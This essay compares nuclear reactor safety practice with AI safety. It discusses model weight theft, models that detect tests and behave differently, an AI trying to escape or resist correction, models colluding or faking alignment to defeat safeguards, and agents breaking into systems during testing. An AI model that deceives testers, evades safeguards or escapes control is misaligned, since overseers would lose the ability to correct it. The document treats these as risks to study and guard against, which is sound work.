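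No AI developer can predict a model's behaviour this precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that inspectors and rulebooks would not have made a pile safe if its builders had known nothing about neutrons, and would not protect an AI developer either.

Fermi understood the reactor better than anyone, but he still wanted backups in case he was wrong. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency control rod, and others waited above the reactor with a cadmium solution that would absorb neutrons. Later accidents happened to people who understood fission well, including the crew that misread a gauge at Three Mile Island.

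Yudkowsky and Soares are right on the narrower point that nuclear procedures help because engineers can describe a safe reactor. They know, for instance, that water must cover the core. Nobody can yet describe a safe state inside an AI model as clearly, so an inspector would have much less to check.

### What could limit an AI accident

A reactor accident cannot release more radioactive material than the site contains, and after shutdown the heat from the fuel falls along a known curve. An AI model is in one way easier to deal with, because it produces no decay heat and stops as soon as its computers do. But stopping the computers helps only if the developer controls every copy. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are a file that a thief could run on other computers. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent of this. In *Won't AI differ from all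 the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nuclear weapons do not copy or improve themselves.

Developers can set their own limits by restricting how many computers a model can use and what it can reach. Testing a model on computers with no physical connection to the internet would be a fairly firm limit. A software setting is weaker because it can be set wrongly, as happened when a misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access.

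Even a limit calculated from physics can be wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would take no part in the reaction. By contrast, when Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied whether a bomb could ignite the air, they assumed the worst about reactions that nobody had measured. A developer who assumes an ability is absent because testers haven't seen it is reasoning more like the designers of Castle Bravo.

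### Failure modes and experience

Reactor analysts can group thousands of faults by their effect on a few things, such as the cooling of the fuel. AI accidents have no such common physical cause. A model that helps someone make a virus and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could do great harm in unrelated ways. Standard engineering methods still find some of the hazards. Kierans and colleagues cite work by Rismani and others, who found that methods from aviation and medical devices were useful for machine learning but that developers also had to keep monitoring systems after release.

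The nuclear industry also began without a complete list of possible failures. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors partly to decades of "extensive trial and error", the approach Robinson wants OpenAI to abandon. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people can learn from a reactor explosion, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligent AI that killed everyone. Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes them as calling this the "gap between before and after". Safe behaviour while an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction may be a poor guide to how it would behave once it could do both.

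The experience so far would be weak evidence even without that gap. Suppose ten companies each ran frontier models for three years without a catastrophe. By the 3/N rule, those 30 company-years would show only that catastrophes probably happen less than once in ten company-years, which could still mean almost one a year across the ten companies. Developers also replace their models every few months, so much of the record concerns systems they no longer use.

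AI developers have two advantages over nuclear operators. First, they can put a model into the same dangerous situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a full-sized reactor. If a model behaved well in all 3,000 tests that resembled real use, its failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000. Second, they have many minor incidents to study. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of them. Many of these may be trivial, but analysts could search them for precursors of serious accidents.

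MacCarthy and Beier also stress that the summer's cyberattacks happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models involved. The explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test too. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered the attacks.

### Systems that respond to tests

Repeated tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A pump or a valve cannot detect a test, but Robinson warned that models are getting better at doing so and might behave differently in real use.

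An AI model that deliberately evades its safeguards is more like a disloyal employee than a faulty pump. People at nuclear plants can also evade safeguards deliberately, as when Chubu's staff chose their earthquake waves to satisfy the regulator's check. But the main methods of reactor safety analysis were not designed for a determined opponent. WASH-1400's totals and INSAG's 1988 principles both left out sabotage.

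The nuclear industry deals with disloyal employees through security rules. American plants must be able to defend themselves against a specified group of attackers, who may have inside help. The NRC tests these defences with mock attacks, and it does not need to know how likely a real attack is. AI developers could use the same method by assuming that a model is trying to escape and having a skilled team test whether the safeguards would stop it. The test would be reliable only if the team were at least as resourceful as the model.

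### Whether AI safeguards fail together

AI companies also say that they use defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different ways of making a model behave as intended, known as alignment techniques, would fail for different reasons. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- **Cost:** companies are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept a less capable model.
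- **Capability:** models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** models work together to defeat safeguards.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
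- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then judged which conditions threatened each of seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, fine-tuning, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
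| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, fine-tuning, checking, generalisation; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model, such as those linked to honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; perhaps capability and collusion |
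| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and developers train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation; perhaps deception and collusion |

The last row is uncertain because Dung and Mai's text and table disagree about deception and collusion.

The three techniques at the top need few extra resources and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore have far less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

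Dung and Mai show how much independence matters with an example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If the failures always coincide, ten safeguards are no better than one. The beta-factor model gives a result between these extremes. If only a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared with the others, all ten fail together about once in 100 times.

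The study describes its analysis as exploratory and has no data from which to estimate the shared fraction for real techniques. Two techniques might also both be vulnerable to more capable models but fail at different levels of capability. Cost differs from the other problems because it gives companies a reason not to use a technique at all, as it did with TEPCO's seawall.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and tests of finished models. The seven techniques they covered all try to produce a well-behaved model, so in nuclear terms they belong to level 1 of defence in depth. Limits on what a model can access belong to later levels and could still work if training failed. These limits need separate controls, however, because one setting can disable several safeguards, as it did at Anthropic.

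### Three objections and the replies

Some critics cite nuclear power as a warning against regulation. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, argues that excessive rules held back a technology whose safety record was already nearly flawless. For the period between 1957 and the Three Mile Island accident, it counts one nuclear accident, a 1961 explosion that killed three workers, and 4,860 deaths in coal mines. The count omits the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor and the fire at Browns Ferry, but nuclear power has still killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity.

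The American think tank CNAS (2025) replies that disasters and public backlash derailed nuclear power, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. Neither account is complete. American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and costs were rising, partly as a result of regulation.

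Someone can also consistently believe that governments regulate reactors too strictly and AI too loosely. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that air travel may be so safe that looser rules would save lives, because cheaper flights would keep people off the roads. How strict the rules should be depends on how bad the worst accident could be, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

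Another objection is that AI has too many uses for a single account of its hazards. A reactor has one main purpose, while the same AI model can write essays, control software and help design drugs. But regulators already deal with varied hazards. The EPA applies one worst-case method to many different chemicals, and Kierans and colleagues point out that EU law separates risky uses, such as screening job applicants, from the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator could prescribe one accident for each main danger, such as the theft of a model or an agent copying itself to outside computers. Like the nuclear industry's design-basis accidents, these would not cover dangers that nobody had thought of.

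The remaining objection is that AI catastrophes are speculative. Kraus (2025) makes this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Defenders of worst-case analysis can answer that WASH-740 was speculative too, because the United States had no full-scale civil power reactor when the AEC published it. But its authors knew roughly how much radioactive material a reactor would hold and how that material would affect people, whereas experts disagree about whether the sequence of events leading to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI could happen at all. The example of WASH-740 is a good reason to study that sequence, but it is not evidence that the sequence is likely.

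Much of what Robinson wants does not depend on settling this. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, doubts many of the claims about superintelligence but thinks strict rules make sense whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or its developers are merely careless. If an agent breaks into a government website during a test, the developer should fix the test environment, whatever later models can do.
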